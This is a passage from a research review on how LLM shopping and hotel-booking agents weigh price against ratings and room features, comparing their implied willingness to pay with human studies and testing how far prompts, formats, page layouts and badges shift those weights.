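| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
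| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

In both orders, all three models valued the view less than the guests did, and club access and free cancellation more. Club access ranked highest for the models, while the guests ranked the view highest. Part of the club's value came from the prompt, which described its breakfast and evening cocktails at some length. A shorter description cut that value roughly in half. Free cancellation had no such description, yet the models valued it at 3 to 13 times the guests' figure.

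The best room has a harbour view, is 16 floors higher than the worst, and includes all four extras. Together, these features are worth about HK$2,070 by the human figures. Gemini-3.1-Pro's figures add up to about HK$2,020 in one order and HK$1,890 in the other. GPT-4o's total is about one and a half times the human total, and Llama 3.3 70B's is at least two and a half times. These sums are rough because they exceed the largest price gap in the experiment, but they suggest that Gemini would spend about as much as the guests overall while dividing it differently among the features.

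The human figures are uncertain. Adjusting them for inflation to 2025 raises them by about 18%, which doesn't change the comparison for the view, the club or cancellation. An account of the study by Hong Kong Polytechnic University gives HK$60 for the smartphone, whereas Reusens and colleagues cite HK$164. It also reports that most guests would pay less for club access than the hotel charged, and that few would pay its current rate for a fully refundable booking. The models would accept higher prices for those two features than the hotel's actual guests would.

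### How large is the gap with people?

PriceBench seems to show a much larger gap. Kireyev converted published human estimates to the value of one review point on a $250 room:

| Type of human evidence | Value of one review point |
|---|---|
| How hotel prices or sales change with review scores | $2 to $22 |
| Expedia searches with randomised rankings | zero |
| Travelocity bookings | about $30 for one site's ratings, $61 for two sites combined |

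The median model's $269 is more than four times the top of this range, and even Gemma2 9B's $68 is slightly above it. Another booking study estimated that the entire step from a rating below 4 out of 5 to one above 4.5 was worth $99.

However, these human figures measure something different from a model's choice between two cards. Studies of hotel prices measure how much more a hotel charges after its reviews improve. That increase depends on competitors and on how many rooms are empty, and a hotel may use better reviews to fill rooms instead of raising its price. The data also don't show which guests would have paid another $100, so price changes can greatly understate what many guests would pay.

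Booking data have a different problem because people search page by page and may never see the better-reviewed hotel, while PriceBench shows the model every option with its score clearly labelled. The booking studies also control for many other features of the hotels, whereas part of the review weight measured in PriceBench may reflect a good location. At least one of the price studies avoids this problem by following the same hotels over time.

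Another explanation is that the model has no budget, so unlike a traveller, it doesn't have less to spend on other things when it pays too much. Buecheler and colleagues argue that a true willingness to pay would require a specified user, a budget and a payoff that rewards honest choices, and PriceBench has none of these. But reminding the model that someone is paying doesn't close the gap. When Kireyev asked six models to book for a value-conscious client, all six valued a review point more than before.

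The Hong Kong comparison suggests that the choice of human study matters a lot. Like the models, the Hong Kong guests made hypothetical choices between described rooms, and Gemini's total nearly matched theirs. People tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands, so the comparison removes one difference between the model and human data. However, it covers only three models, and it tests room features but not review scores.

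No one has yet given the PriceBench tasks to people. The closest substitute is a comparison by Cherep and colleagues. People in that study reacted slightly more to price than to ratings, though neither effect was statistically significant, while most models reacted more to ratings. A choice experiment by Masiero, Yang and Qiu is a better starting point for a human benchmark. In it, 719 tourists in Hong Kong weighed a hotel's online rating against its price, walking time and neighbourhood.

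Most of the tested models probably give reviews more weight than a typical traveller would, since evidence from both hotels and product pages supports this. How much more is unknown, and saying that agents "overpay fourfold" would mistake market prices for personal valuations.

### Evidence on newer models

No study appears to have published comparable dollar values for models released in the second half of 2026. The closest evidence on recent models comes from *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), which tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The researchers created 100 unbranded products, each in five versions of rising price and quality, and asked the models to choose between neighbouring versions. GPT-5.4 scored the quality of each description from 0 to 100.

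Doubling the price of the better version lowered its share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, while doubling its relative quality score raised the share by 44 points. These averages exclude the GPT and Gemini models, for which the researchers could not obtain the necessary probabilities. When told only that the user needed the product, the models chose the premium version almost as often as when given a hint that it was a treat, and much more often than when given a hint that it was a routine purchase. This fits PriceBench's description of agents as leaning towards quality by default. However, there is no natural way to convert a quality score written by another model into money.

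*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found the opposite tendency in agents that operated shopping sites through the screen. Without instructions about what to value, they consistently favoured lower-priced products and often cited affordability or a discount. Real shop pages advertise deals, which the plain PriceBench cards do not. An agent that values reviews highly can also still choose a cheap product, since cheap products can be well reviewed.

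The available tests of newer models don't measure how much the models would pay for quality. Song and colleagues included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash in their accommodation searches, but measured which websites the agents favour. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) tests whether a mixture of fixed rankings could produce the choices that GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash make across different sets of options. Every conditional logit meets this condition, but both models departed from it, GPT-6 Luna by more. The departures may be too small to matter for a sales forecast, but anyone estimating these models' willingness to pay should check how well the logit fits before relying on the ratio of its quality and price coefficients.

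### What users and deployers can do with the figures

A high willingness to pay isn't an error in itself. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* separates firm requirements from preferences. If a user needs a car with six seats, recommending one with five is a mistake. If the user asks for a car that is "large and cheap", one adviser may favour space and another price, and neither is necessarily wrong. The PriceBench prompt states no budget or preference, so a model that books the more expensive hotel hasn't gone against its instructions.

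The trade-off can still be wrong for a particular user. Reusens and colleagues point out that an agent can't observe what its user wants and has to infer it from the prompt, past behaviour and other clues. Without such clues, it applies the same default to everyone. Kireyev calculated from an earlier survey that groups of tourists differ about fourfold in price sensitivity and that 28% of tourists hardly respond to price, so no single default could suit them all.

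Suppose a traveller values a review point at $30 and uses an agent at the PriceBench median. The traveller would pay about $15 more for a hotel that scores half a point higher than a $250 alternative, but the agent would accept up to $178 more. The traveller would never know that the agent had almost chosen the cheaper room. Cherep and colleagues note that customer ratings often track objective quality poorly, so the extra money may not buy a better stay.

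A company deploying an agent can run the same tasks on each candidate model, using its own prompt, and compare both how much more each model will pay for an extra review point and the average price it books. If the trade-off between price and reviews looks wrong, the company can choose another model or state a limit, such as paying at most $3 more for each tenth of a review point. It should then repeat the test, because a two-sentence description of the user made Gemini-3.1-Pro either consider only price or nearly ignore it, depending on the description.

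Reusens and colleagues advise keeping a person involved instead of giving an AI travel agent full autonomy. One way is to show the cheapest hotel that meets the user's requirements next to the agent's choice. In task 113, a traveller whose agent picked the Kimpton would see that the voco costs $133 less and could decide whether the better hotel is worth the difference.

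## Whether the weights hold across prompts

Researchers estimate an agent's weights with one prompt, but companies run the agent with different ones. The PriceBench prompt introduces its two hotels in two plain sentences. A travel company's prompt might add house rules, a customer profile and a different layout for the listings, and any of these could change how the agent weighs price against quality.

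A researcher can change a prompt without changing the purchase, for example by rephrasing the room descriptions, moving the price from the last line to the first, or supplying the same facts as JSON. The weights should hold across these changes because the rooms and the user are the same. Other changes add information about the user. An agent that learns its user is a student on a tight budget should give price more weight, and it would serve the student badly if its weights stayed the same.

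A few changes are harder to classify. A fuller description of a hotel club might change only the wording, or it might add the fact that the club serves breakfast. An instruction to reason before answering adds no facts, but it changes how the agent chooses.

### Comparing ratios when the scale may differ

Raw weights are a poor guide to whether an agent's preferences have changed. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in each of their 240 pairs, Gemini-3.1-Pro's weight on club access fell from 9.94 to 6.83. Its weight on price also shrank, from −13.25 to −10.67, as did its weights on the view, the floor, the minibar and cancellation. Much of the change was therefore in scale, meaning that Gemini followed the fitted formula less closely after the swap. The monetary value of club access fell proportionally less, from HK$849 to HK$725.

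The same difficulty arises with human shoppers. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) explain in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* that some researchers argue much of the apparent variety in people's tastes is a difference in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others.

The usual test, which Swait and Louviere proposed in 1993, checks whether a single set of weights, enlarged or shrunk as a whole, can account for both sets of choices. For two prompts, it works as follows:

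1. Show the agent the same choice sets under both prompts.
2. Fit the choice model to each prompt's choices separately and note the two log-likelihoods, $LL_1$ and $LL_2$.
3. Fit one model to all the choices together. Both prompts share the weights $\beta$, but the second prompt has its own scale $s$, while the first prompt's scale stays at 1.
4. Compare the fits.

$$V^{(1)} = \beta^{\top}x, \qquad V^{(2)} = s\,\beta^{\top}x, \qquad LR = 2\,(LL_1 + LL_2 - LL_{\text{pooled}})$$

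If the prompts differ only in scale, $LR$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, where $K$ is the number of weights. The seven attributes of the Hong Kong rooms give six degrees of freedom, so values above 12.6 are significant at the 5% level. Each prompt should have a separate constant for position, so that a stronger tendency to choose the first option isn't mistaken for a change in the weights. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, a study of how people choose between modes of transport, uses a similar test to compare several types of question.

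When $LR$ is below the cutoff, the researcher can then test whether $s$ differs from 1. Above the cutoff, $s$ has no clear meaning, because no single factor relates the two sets of weights. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports an $LR$ above the cutoff (44.47) for participants in South Africa and Zimbabwe, so the researchers couldn't test for a difference in scale and modelled the two groups separately.

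A significant result doesn't show which weights changed relative to the others. To find out, the researcher can let every weight differ between prompts except one, which has to stay equal so that the model can identify the scale. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compares Scotland with Sweden, fixed an attribute on which the two countries showed no significant difference. For a buying agent, the natural choice is price:

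$$V^{(m)} = s_m\left(-\ln p + w_m^{\top}x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the prompt, $p$ is the price, $x$ no longer includes price, and each entry of $w_m$ is an attribute's weight divided by the absolute value of the price weight. Comparing $w_1$ with $w_2$ therefore compares willingness to pay under the two prompts. This version fails when the price weight is close to zero, as it was for Phi-4 Mini with JSON records.

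The test treats the two sets of choices as independent, although both involve the same products. It is safer to resample whole choice sets, refit the model for both prompts each time, and see how much the difference between $w_1$ and $w_2$ varies. The researcher should also decide in advance how large a difference matters, for instance a 20% change in willingness to pay, because with enough choice sets even a trivial effect of wording becomes statistically significant.

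### How much of a change is sampling noise

GPT-4o valued the harbour view at HK$116 with the rooms in one order and HK$365 with the order reversed. This threefold difference could be due to chance. The underlying weights are 0.32, which isn't significantly different from zero, and 1.14, which is. Reusens and colleagues don't report standard errors, but the significance levels of GPT-4o's other weights suggest about 0.3 for a feature like the view. If so, and if the two runs are independent, the difference of 0.82 between the weights has a standard error of roughly 0.4 and is about two standard errors from zero. The experiment produced 18 such comparisons (six features for each of three models), so at least one gap of that size would probably appear even if reversing the order had no systematic effect.

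None of this proves that GPT-4o values the view consistently. The experiment is too small to tell.

A researcher can measure the noise directly by running the original prompt again on freshly drawn pairs. If new pairs move the estimates as much as a new wording does, the researcher has little reason to attribute the change to wording. As described earlier, a second set of pairs moved the values of GPT-4o and especially Llama 3.3 70B more than those of Gemini-3.1-Pro. Wording can't explain those shifts, so part of the spread in GPT-4o's and Llama's results is probably noise.

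At temperature 0, a simpler check needs no choice model. Because the pairs are identical under both prompts, the researcher can look at the ones where the agent's choice changed. Suppose a new wording changes 12 choices between a harbour room and a city room. If 11 of them switch to the harbour room, the wording has very likely raised the value the agent places on the view. If six switch each way, the agent was probably close to indifferent in those pairs, and the wording shifted its choices in no consistent direction.

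### Paraphrases, row order and JSON

Kireyev tested six models with the original hotel cards and four variations. The table gives the value of one more review point on a $250 room, with standard errors in parentheses. The baseline figures differ slightly from the main PriceBench results because they come from a subset of the tasks.

| Model | Original card | JSON | Price listed first | Value-conscious client | Reasoning first |
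|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 (8) | $43 (6) | $98 (11) | $215 (23) | $37 (14) |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 (20) | $203 (84) | $134 (22) | $150 (20) | $56 (15) |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 (25) | $228 (21) | $241 (22) | $632 (78) | Not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 (17) | $253 (20) | $173 (14) | $427 (38) | $176 (16) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 (46) | $619 (72) | $465 (49) | $748 (97) | $281 (24) |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 (216) | No estimate | $1,406 (493) | $1,063 (234) | $147 (20) |

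JSON and the new row order are the two changes that keep the prompt's meaning, and the ranking of the models largely held under both. Under JSON, the five models with an estimate kept the same order. With the price listed first, only Gemma3 27B and GPT-5.4 Mini changed places, and they had been $3 apart. This is a fairly easy test, though, because Kireyev picked models from across the whole range. Phi-4 Mini, for example, would still have ranked first if its value had halved.

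The dollar values are less consistent across formats. Gemma2 9B's value fell from $70 to $43 under JSON and rose to $98 with the price first, so the price-first estimate is more than twice the JSON one. Assuming the estimates are independent, these are the only two of the 11 format changes that exceed two standard errors. GPT-5.4 Mini's values under the two new formats, $253 and $173, also differ clearly from each other. A paired analysis of the same tasks might detect more differences, but most of the changes in these two columns are small enough to be noise.

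When the price moved to the first line, GPT-5.4 Nano's weights on price and on the review score both fell by about 22%. This is a change in scale rather than taste, because the model chose less consistently but valued a review point the same relative to price. Under JSON, Gemma2 9B's price weight grew by 29% while its review weight shrank by 22%. A change in scale moves all the weights in the same direction, so it can't explain this result.

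Qwen3 4B almost stopped responding to the attributes under JSON. Its price weight fell by three quarters, its review weight fell by more than half, and its pseudo-R² dropped from 0.129 to 0.013. Its dollar value rose from $128 to $203, but the $203 has a standard error of $84, and the rise alone would be misleading as evidence that the model gave quality more weight.

When the price was listed first, its weight fell for five of the six models, though only slightly for Qwen3 4B. The original card lists the price last in each option, and information near the end of a description may carry more weight than information at the start. The experiment can't confirm this because it tested only one new order.

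Reusens and colleagues reworded the descriptions of their Hong Kong rooms in three ways. The resulting values varied least for Gemini-3.1-Pro, more for GPT-4o and most for Llama 3.3 70B, whose values for the view, club access and the smartphone were sometimes negative. One rewording called the club's amenities "exclusive", another described them as "perks" that the guest could "enjoy", and the third reduced the sentences to short labels. Some of the spread may be a response to the sales language in the first two, so a study of paraphrasing alone should leave such words out.

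Converting the prices to US dollars made less difference. The values were broadly similar once converted back, although GPT-4o's figure for club access became more extreme and one of Llama's two figures for a higher floor turned negative.

### When a longer description adds information

In the Hong Kong study, shortening the description of the hotel club roughly halved the club's value. For Llama 3.3 70B, the value fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when the prompt no longer said that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails. In a separate test, the researchers added text about beautiful boats, famous owners and sunsets over the water to the description of the harbour view. The view's value nearly doubled for Gemini-3.1-Pro and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama.

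Reusens and colleagues treat both results as effects of positive framing, which a hotel could exploit by writing more about whatever it wants to sell. That is a fair reading of the view test, because only the harbour rooms received added text. The text includes some loosely factual details, such as a distant horizon and a sunset, but most of it is praise.

The club result is easier to justify. Breakfast and cocktails are worth money, so a guest who knows the club includes them should pay more for access than one who knows only that there is a club. The explanation of what the club includes also appeared in the descriptions of rooms without access, so the agent knew what those rooms lacked, and the rooms with access didn't benefit from a longer description. The agent may still have overvalued the club because the explanation drew attention to it, but the drop of almost half isn't evidence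 of that on its own.

A researcher can separate the two effects by varying facts and length independently. One version would say in a few words that the club serves breakfast and cocktails, a second would take three sentences to say the same, and a third would add praise but no facts. If the value rises only when the facts appear, the agent is responding to information. A cleaner solution is to make breakfast a separate attribute with its own weight, as PriceBench does.

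Word choice may matter more than length. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 act as a seller's assistant and rewrite one product's title in each category, with instructions not to invent features. In the mousepad category, the new title was shorter and added little except the word "Large", but the product's share rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, one of the largest effects in the experiment. The share rose by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by a statistically insignificant 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three quarters of the combinations of category and buying model, the rewritten title made no significant difference.

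Changing one product's title doesn't necessarily change the agent's weights on price and ratings. In a choice model with product fixed effects, it would mainly change that product's constant. The Hong Kong descriptions, however, use the same text for every room with the feature, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the feature's weight.

### Changing the form of the answer

When Kireyev let five models reason before naming a hotel, the value of a review point fell for all of them, as described earlier. The models' ranking by that value also shifted more than under the other changes. Phi-4 Mini dropped from first to third, and the rank correlation with the original values was 0.70, even though the models received no new information about the hotels or the user.

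Which of Phi-4 Mini's two figures is relevant depends on whether the real agent reasons before it buys, and neither is the model's true valuation. Reasoning made only one of the five models more consistent. Qwen3 4B's pseudo-R² rose from 0.129 to 0.296, but the other four models' fell, with Gemma2 9B's falling by half.

A researcher could avoid the choice model by asking the agent for an amount of money instead. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such amounts agree with each other. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a written description of a user's preferences. They asked the models how much the user would pay at most for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another.

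A model's answers to different questions should be consistent. If it puts the most a user would pay at $300 for one room and $240 for another, its answer to a direct comparison should be that the user is indifferent when the first room costs $60 more. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to average out random variation, then looked for the set of values that best reproduced all the answers. For hotels, even the best set missed the average answers by 19% to 45% of the listed price, depending on the model. For flights and apartments, the error was 2% to 6%. The researchers caution against reading much into that contrast, because the hotel test had only three rooms and a different arrangement of questions.

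Some of the disagreements would change what the agent books. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured opposite offers under the two kinds of question in six of 48 comparisons, by margins larger than sampling noise. GPT-5.5 did so once. These results are a good reason to estimate willingness to pay from choices when the agent's job is to choose. They don't show that choices are more consistent than stated amounts, because the study didn't compare the two.

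### Describing the user

Adding one sentence about the client changed the PriceBench values more than either change of format did. All six models put a higher dollar value on a review point when Kireyev had them book for a value-conscious client, although a reader might expect them to become thriftier. The increase is clear for the two Gemma models and the two GPT-5.4 models, but the changes for Qwen3 4B and Phi-4 Mini are well within the noise.

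The review weight rose for all six models, and the price weight shrank for the four whose review weight clearly rose. The models may have interpreted "value-conscious" to mean that the client wants quality for the money, which is a reasonable reading of an ambiguous word. Alternatively, any mention of a client may make a model more likely to avoid a bad hotel. A control prompt that mentions a client without describing them would distinguish these explanations. Either way, a company that wants an agent to favor low prices should write "cheap" or state a budget, and then check the result.

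A prompt can also describe a user through past bookings, though a model may infer more from them than the researcher intends. Reusens and colleagues added either one or three earlier choices to the prompt. After three bookings of the more expensive room, the value of club access rose 6.4-fold for Llama 3.3 70B, 8.5-fold for GPT-4o and 10-fold for Gemini-3.1-Pro. An increase makes sense, but the amounts far exceed the price gaps in the experiment and shouldn't be taken literally.

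The effects of cheap bookings were less regular. A single example, built so that the two rooms differed as much as possible, lowered every value for Llama and Gemini but raised five of the six for GPT-4o. Three cheap bookings lowered most values but raised the value of the harbour view for all three models. A past booking is a choice between whole rooms, so if the cheaper rooms in the examples faced the harbour, an agent could reasonably infer that the user likes harbour views. To isolate the effect of thrift, a researcher should use several sets of examples in which the cheaper room is equally likely to have each of the other features.

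The weights should change when a model is given information about the user, so the test is whether they change in the right direction and by a sensible amount. The earlier study of Hong Kong guests gives a rough idea of a sensible amount, because it reported business and leisure travellers separately. Business travellers valued nearly every feature about 25% more than leisure travellers did. For free cancellation, the figures were HK$144 and HK$115. The models' weights shifted much more. Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied a value for free cancellation of HK$414 when the user was a budget-minded student and HK$3,604 when the user was a business traveller. For GPT-4o, the values were HK$370 and HK$1,073.

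The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the business traveller in their prompts, with every expense paid, was a more extreme case than someone on an ordinary work trip. More detail in the prompt could also bring the values closer to human ones. When the student description came with three cheap bookings, Llama's value for free cancellation fell to HK$164, and the negative values that the description alone had produced disappeared.

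A stricter test would give the agent a preference with a known price. If the prompt includes the sentence "The user would pay up to HK$300 more for a harbour view", the estimated value of the view should be close to HK$300. Repeating the test with HK$100 and HK$600 would show whether the agent follows the amount or responds only to the fact that the user likes the view. It would also show how much the agent's own default valuation still affects its choices after the user has stated theirs.

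### Two added instructions in ACES

Allouah and colleagues ran their mock shop with the default prompt and two longer versions. The first tells the agent not to be influenced by a product's position, and the second adds "The user is price sensitive." to that instruction. They publish the weights for all three prompts but don't convert them into price headroom. The table shows the headroom for an extra 0.1 stars, calculated from these weights with the formula given earlier. The default figures differ slightly from the previous ones because they come from a rerun in September 2025.

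| | Default | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 68% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 34% | 2% |

The instruction about position should not change how the models trade off price against rating, and it mostly didn't. Given the published standard errors, even the increase from 32% to 39% could be noise. The instruction was less successful at countering position bias, since all three models still favoured the top row.

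Adding the instruction about position changed how the models treated badges. With the default prompt, an "Overall Pick" badge gave a seller 79% headroom with Claude Sonnet 4 and 205% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the instruction, these figures fell to 48% and 107%. The likely reason is that the next sentence of the prompt limits the agent to the title, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags", which implies that badges can be discounted. A researcher who checked only the position weights would have missed that a prompt meant to remove the influence of position had weakened the influence of badges.

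The sentence about price had a far greater effect. Compared with the otherwise identical second prompt, it multiplied the price weight by 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 5.3 for GPT-4.1, and it reduced the rating weight by 52% to 76%. Because the weights moved in opposite directions, this is a change in taste and not just in scale. On a $50 product, the value of an extra 0.1 stars fell from about $19 to less than $2 for Claude Sonnet 4, and from about $34 to $2.40 for GPT-4.1. The effect was similar when the agents received the products as JSON instead of a web page, with headroom of 3% to 6%.

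These shifts are larger than the differences between the models. Under the default prompt, GPT-4.1 allowed about twice as much price headroom as Claude Sonnet 4, but adding one sentence about the user reduced the headroom roughly tenfold for both. A seller who set prices using the default figures would lose most of the customers whose agents have been told the user is price sensitive. The added sentence includes no amount, so we can't tell whether 4% is what such a user would want.

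### The task around the purchase

An agent may also choose among the same products for the same user as part of different larger tasks, such as planning a trip or drafting a gift guide. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of change outside shopping. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of countries or outcomes, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

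The surrounding task affected choices much more than the wording did. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the country choices in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. Rankings of the 50 outcomes stayed very similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another differed between tasks by a median factor of 2.47 across pairs of outcomes, and 1.89 for trades between money and human lives.

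The factor of 2.47 somewhat overstates the effect of the task, because it divides the largest of five estimates by the smallest, and sampling noise alone would push that ratio above 1. The average difference between two tasks was a factor of 1.55. Choices about lives and countries may also shift more with the task than choices about hotels, whose prices and ratings are on the page. Still, PriceBench shows a similar pattern, with rankings more stable than dollar values.

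Trhlik and colleagues also found that the prompt without a task differed from the other prompts more than any prompt except the Reddit post did, so it was not a neutral midpoint. The weights from a bare shopping prompt may likewise not be an average of the agent's weights in other contexts. Averaging over several prompts can also mislead. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's inconsistent choices come from several different rankings within the model, and not only from noise. If an agent favors low prices in half of its contexts and quality in the other half, its average weights describe neither. A company should therefore estimate the weights separately for each job its agent does, and average them only if the pooled test finds no difference.

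## Whether the weights hold across page layouts and model versions

A company that deploys a buying agent controls the prompt, but the shop decides how the products appear and the model's provider decides when the model changes. The same agent may see eight kettles as a grid of pictures in one shop and as a data feed in another. If its weights on price and ratings change with the layout, an estimate from one page is of little use for predicting its choices on another.

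The most direct evidence comes from ACES, in which Allouah and colleagues gave three models the same randomised products as a screenshot and as a JSON list. The screenshot showed the mock shop, with eight products in two rows of four. The list gave titles, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, but no pictures.

### Position on the shop page

All three models favour the top row, but they favour different columns. The table shows the share of choices each slot would get if all eight products were identical, calculated from the published position weights. Without position effects, every slot would get 12.5%.

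| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom row | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom row | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom row | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top would let a seller raise its price by 113% with Claude Sonnet 4, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash without losing sales. With Claude, a $50 product in the bottom row would sell equally well at about $106 in the top row. The larger figures are rough, since ACES rarely changed a price by more than a factor of two. Even so, the row affects Claude's and GPT-4.1's choices more than an extra tenth of a star does, which would offset price increases of 35% and 67%, respectively.

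Badges also change what the agents buy. The "Overall Pick" badge, which marks a product as the shop's own recommendation, adds 92% headroom with Claude, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" badge makes all three models less likely to choose a product, so it offsets part of the benefit of paying for a place in the top row. When the weights for the row and the "Sponsored" badge are added together, a sponsored product that moves up a row gains 96% headroom with Claude and 64% with GPT-4.1, but only 4% with Gemini.

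### The same products as a list

Position still matters when the agent gets a JSON list instead of a page. Given eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 chooses the first 30% of the time and the last 4% of the time, with a nearly steady decline in between. GPT-4.1 chooses the first 27% of the time, and its choices among the rest show no clear pattern by position. Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses the third most often, 22% of the time.

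Allouah and colleagues conclude that position effects don't come from the way the models read a screenshot. The effects do appear when the models read a list instead, but they might still be larger on the page. Comparing raw weights can't show whether they are, because the models follow the choice formula more closely when they read the list, which makes the weights larger. Claude's rating weight, for example, is 4.913 on the page and 9.701 on the list, and its price weight is −1.623 on the page and −2.575 on the list.

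Ratios remove that difference in scale. The paper converts only the page weights into price headroom, so the list figures below are new calculations from its published list weights. The top row holds the first four products in reading order, so the last line compares the top row's advantage with the average advantage of the first four list places over the last four.

| Headroom, page / list | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
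|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more stars | 35% / 46% | 67% / 62% | 28% / 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% / 24% | 37% / 32% | 17% / 25% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% / 168% | 65% / 178% | 138% / 253% |
| Place among the first four | 113% / 47% | 91% / 11% | 17% / 15% |

The value of a better rating changes little. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the differences are within the noise implied by the published standard errors. Claude's increase from 35% to 46% is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real, but the value is still highest for GPT-4.1 and lowest for Gemini.

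The badge's weight is far less stable. The contrast is clearest in GPT-4.1, whose weights on price, rating and reviews are all 28% to 47% larger in the list than on the page, much as a change in scale would produce, while its weight on "Overall Pick" triples and its penalty for "Sponsored" becomes seven times as large. A sponsored product would have to cut its price by 14% on the page to make up for the label, and by 53% in the list. The headroom figures for the badge in the list are well beyond the price changes ACES tested, so they are better evidence of a large increase than of its exact size.

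The effect of position changes in the opposite direction for Claude and GPT-4.1. Being in the first half of the products has a much smaller effect in the list than on the page, so the page probably strengthens these two models' preference for early products.

A platform could therefore use the page estimates as a first guess for how an agent trades price against ratings in a data feed, but it would need to measure the effects of badges and ranking again.

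### Why a badge may count for more in a list

Unlike the page, the list has no pictures, runs in one column, and gives every product a labelled field showing whether it is the overall pick. On the page, a small graphic on one product marks the pick. An agent is very unlikely to miss a field marked "true" for one product and "false" for seven others.

The order of the answer also differs, because the agent has to explain its criteria before it buys on the page but gives the product number before a brief reason in the list. This could account for some of the change, since Kireyev notes that the dollar values in PriceBench also depend on the format used to query the model.

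The prompt may also have differed. The list prompt in the paper doesn't single out badges, but the version in Allouah and colleagues' slides asks the agent to consider "any special tags or offers". The slides report the same list weights as the paper. If the prompt in the slides produced those weights, that instruction would explain part of the badge's extra influence.

The estimates for Gemini are also less precise in the list, because the researchers ran only 100 choice sets per category for it, compared with 500 for the other two models.

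Structured data can increase the effect of a seller's claims even if the pictures and layout stay the same. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When they passed it the product cards as a structured object, the price premium that offset a strong popularity claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. This supports the idea that format matters, but it doesn't explain the ACES models' results, because Jev works differently from those models.

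### Pictures, labels and visual emphasis

Experiments that change one visual feature at a time help narrow down the possible causes. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), a study of agents that click on web pages, reports that a high-contrast background and a larger product card consistently attract more clicks.

Nearly every agent clicks on a product less often when it is moved from the top of the page to the middle or bottom. Changing the font or text colour has no consistent effect.

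In that study, blurring the whole product card reduced clicks, but blurring only the picture rarely did, so the agents apparently relied more on the text than on the picture. The missing pictures may therefore explain less of the difference between the ACES page and list than the labelled fields or the order of the answer do.

Images can also make an agent choose by position and ignore everything else. When Buecheler and colleagues showed products as images, the bias towards the first option became so strong that they couldn't estimate a price for any visual cue. This isn't true of every agent that reads images, since the three ACES models clearly responded to price and ratings in screenshots. But the risk is a reason to repeat the screening for position-locked models whenever a text experiment becomes a visual one.

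The hotel studies did not establish whether models prefer the first position or the letter A. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), which used lists of five hotels, has the same limitation. Across all its models, a hotel in a lower position was recommended only 2 to 4 percentage points less often than the hotel listed first. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the first position's advantage was about 26 points. The plan was to separate the effects of position and letter using the probabilities that models assign to each letter, but none of the models returned usable probabilities.

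In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) solved this by varying letter and position independently. They rendered shelves of 12 products and rotated the products through every position. The letters ran in reading order, in reverse or at random, so the letter A often appeared somewhere other than the top left. Some images turned the shelf upside down but kept the letters upright, and others showed identical blank packs. They then used a conditional logit to estimate separate weights for the product, the letter and the position.

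Both biases appeared in the tested models, which include GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, all far newer than those in ACES. The letter A alone multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by up to 8.8, and the models favoured the top of the image several times more strongly than people do. In ACES, the top row multiplied the odds by 3.4 with Claude Sonnet 4. The tested models' preferences among products nevertheless stayed the same across camera views and wordings.

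Because the biases were similar across product categories, Kim and colleagues could estimate them once for each type of image and subtract them. They tested this correction on shelf photos in which they had painted the labelled products grey. Qwen3.8-Flash chose the first letter 45.3% of the time before the correction and 13.9% after it, where an even choice would give 9.0%. The models were playing human shoppers, so their product preferences are weak evidence about buying agents, but the same method can be applied directly to those agents.

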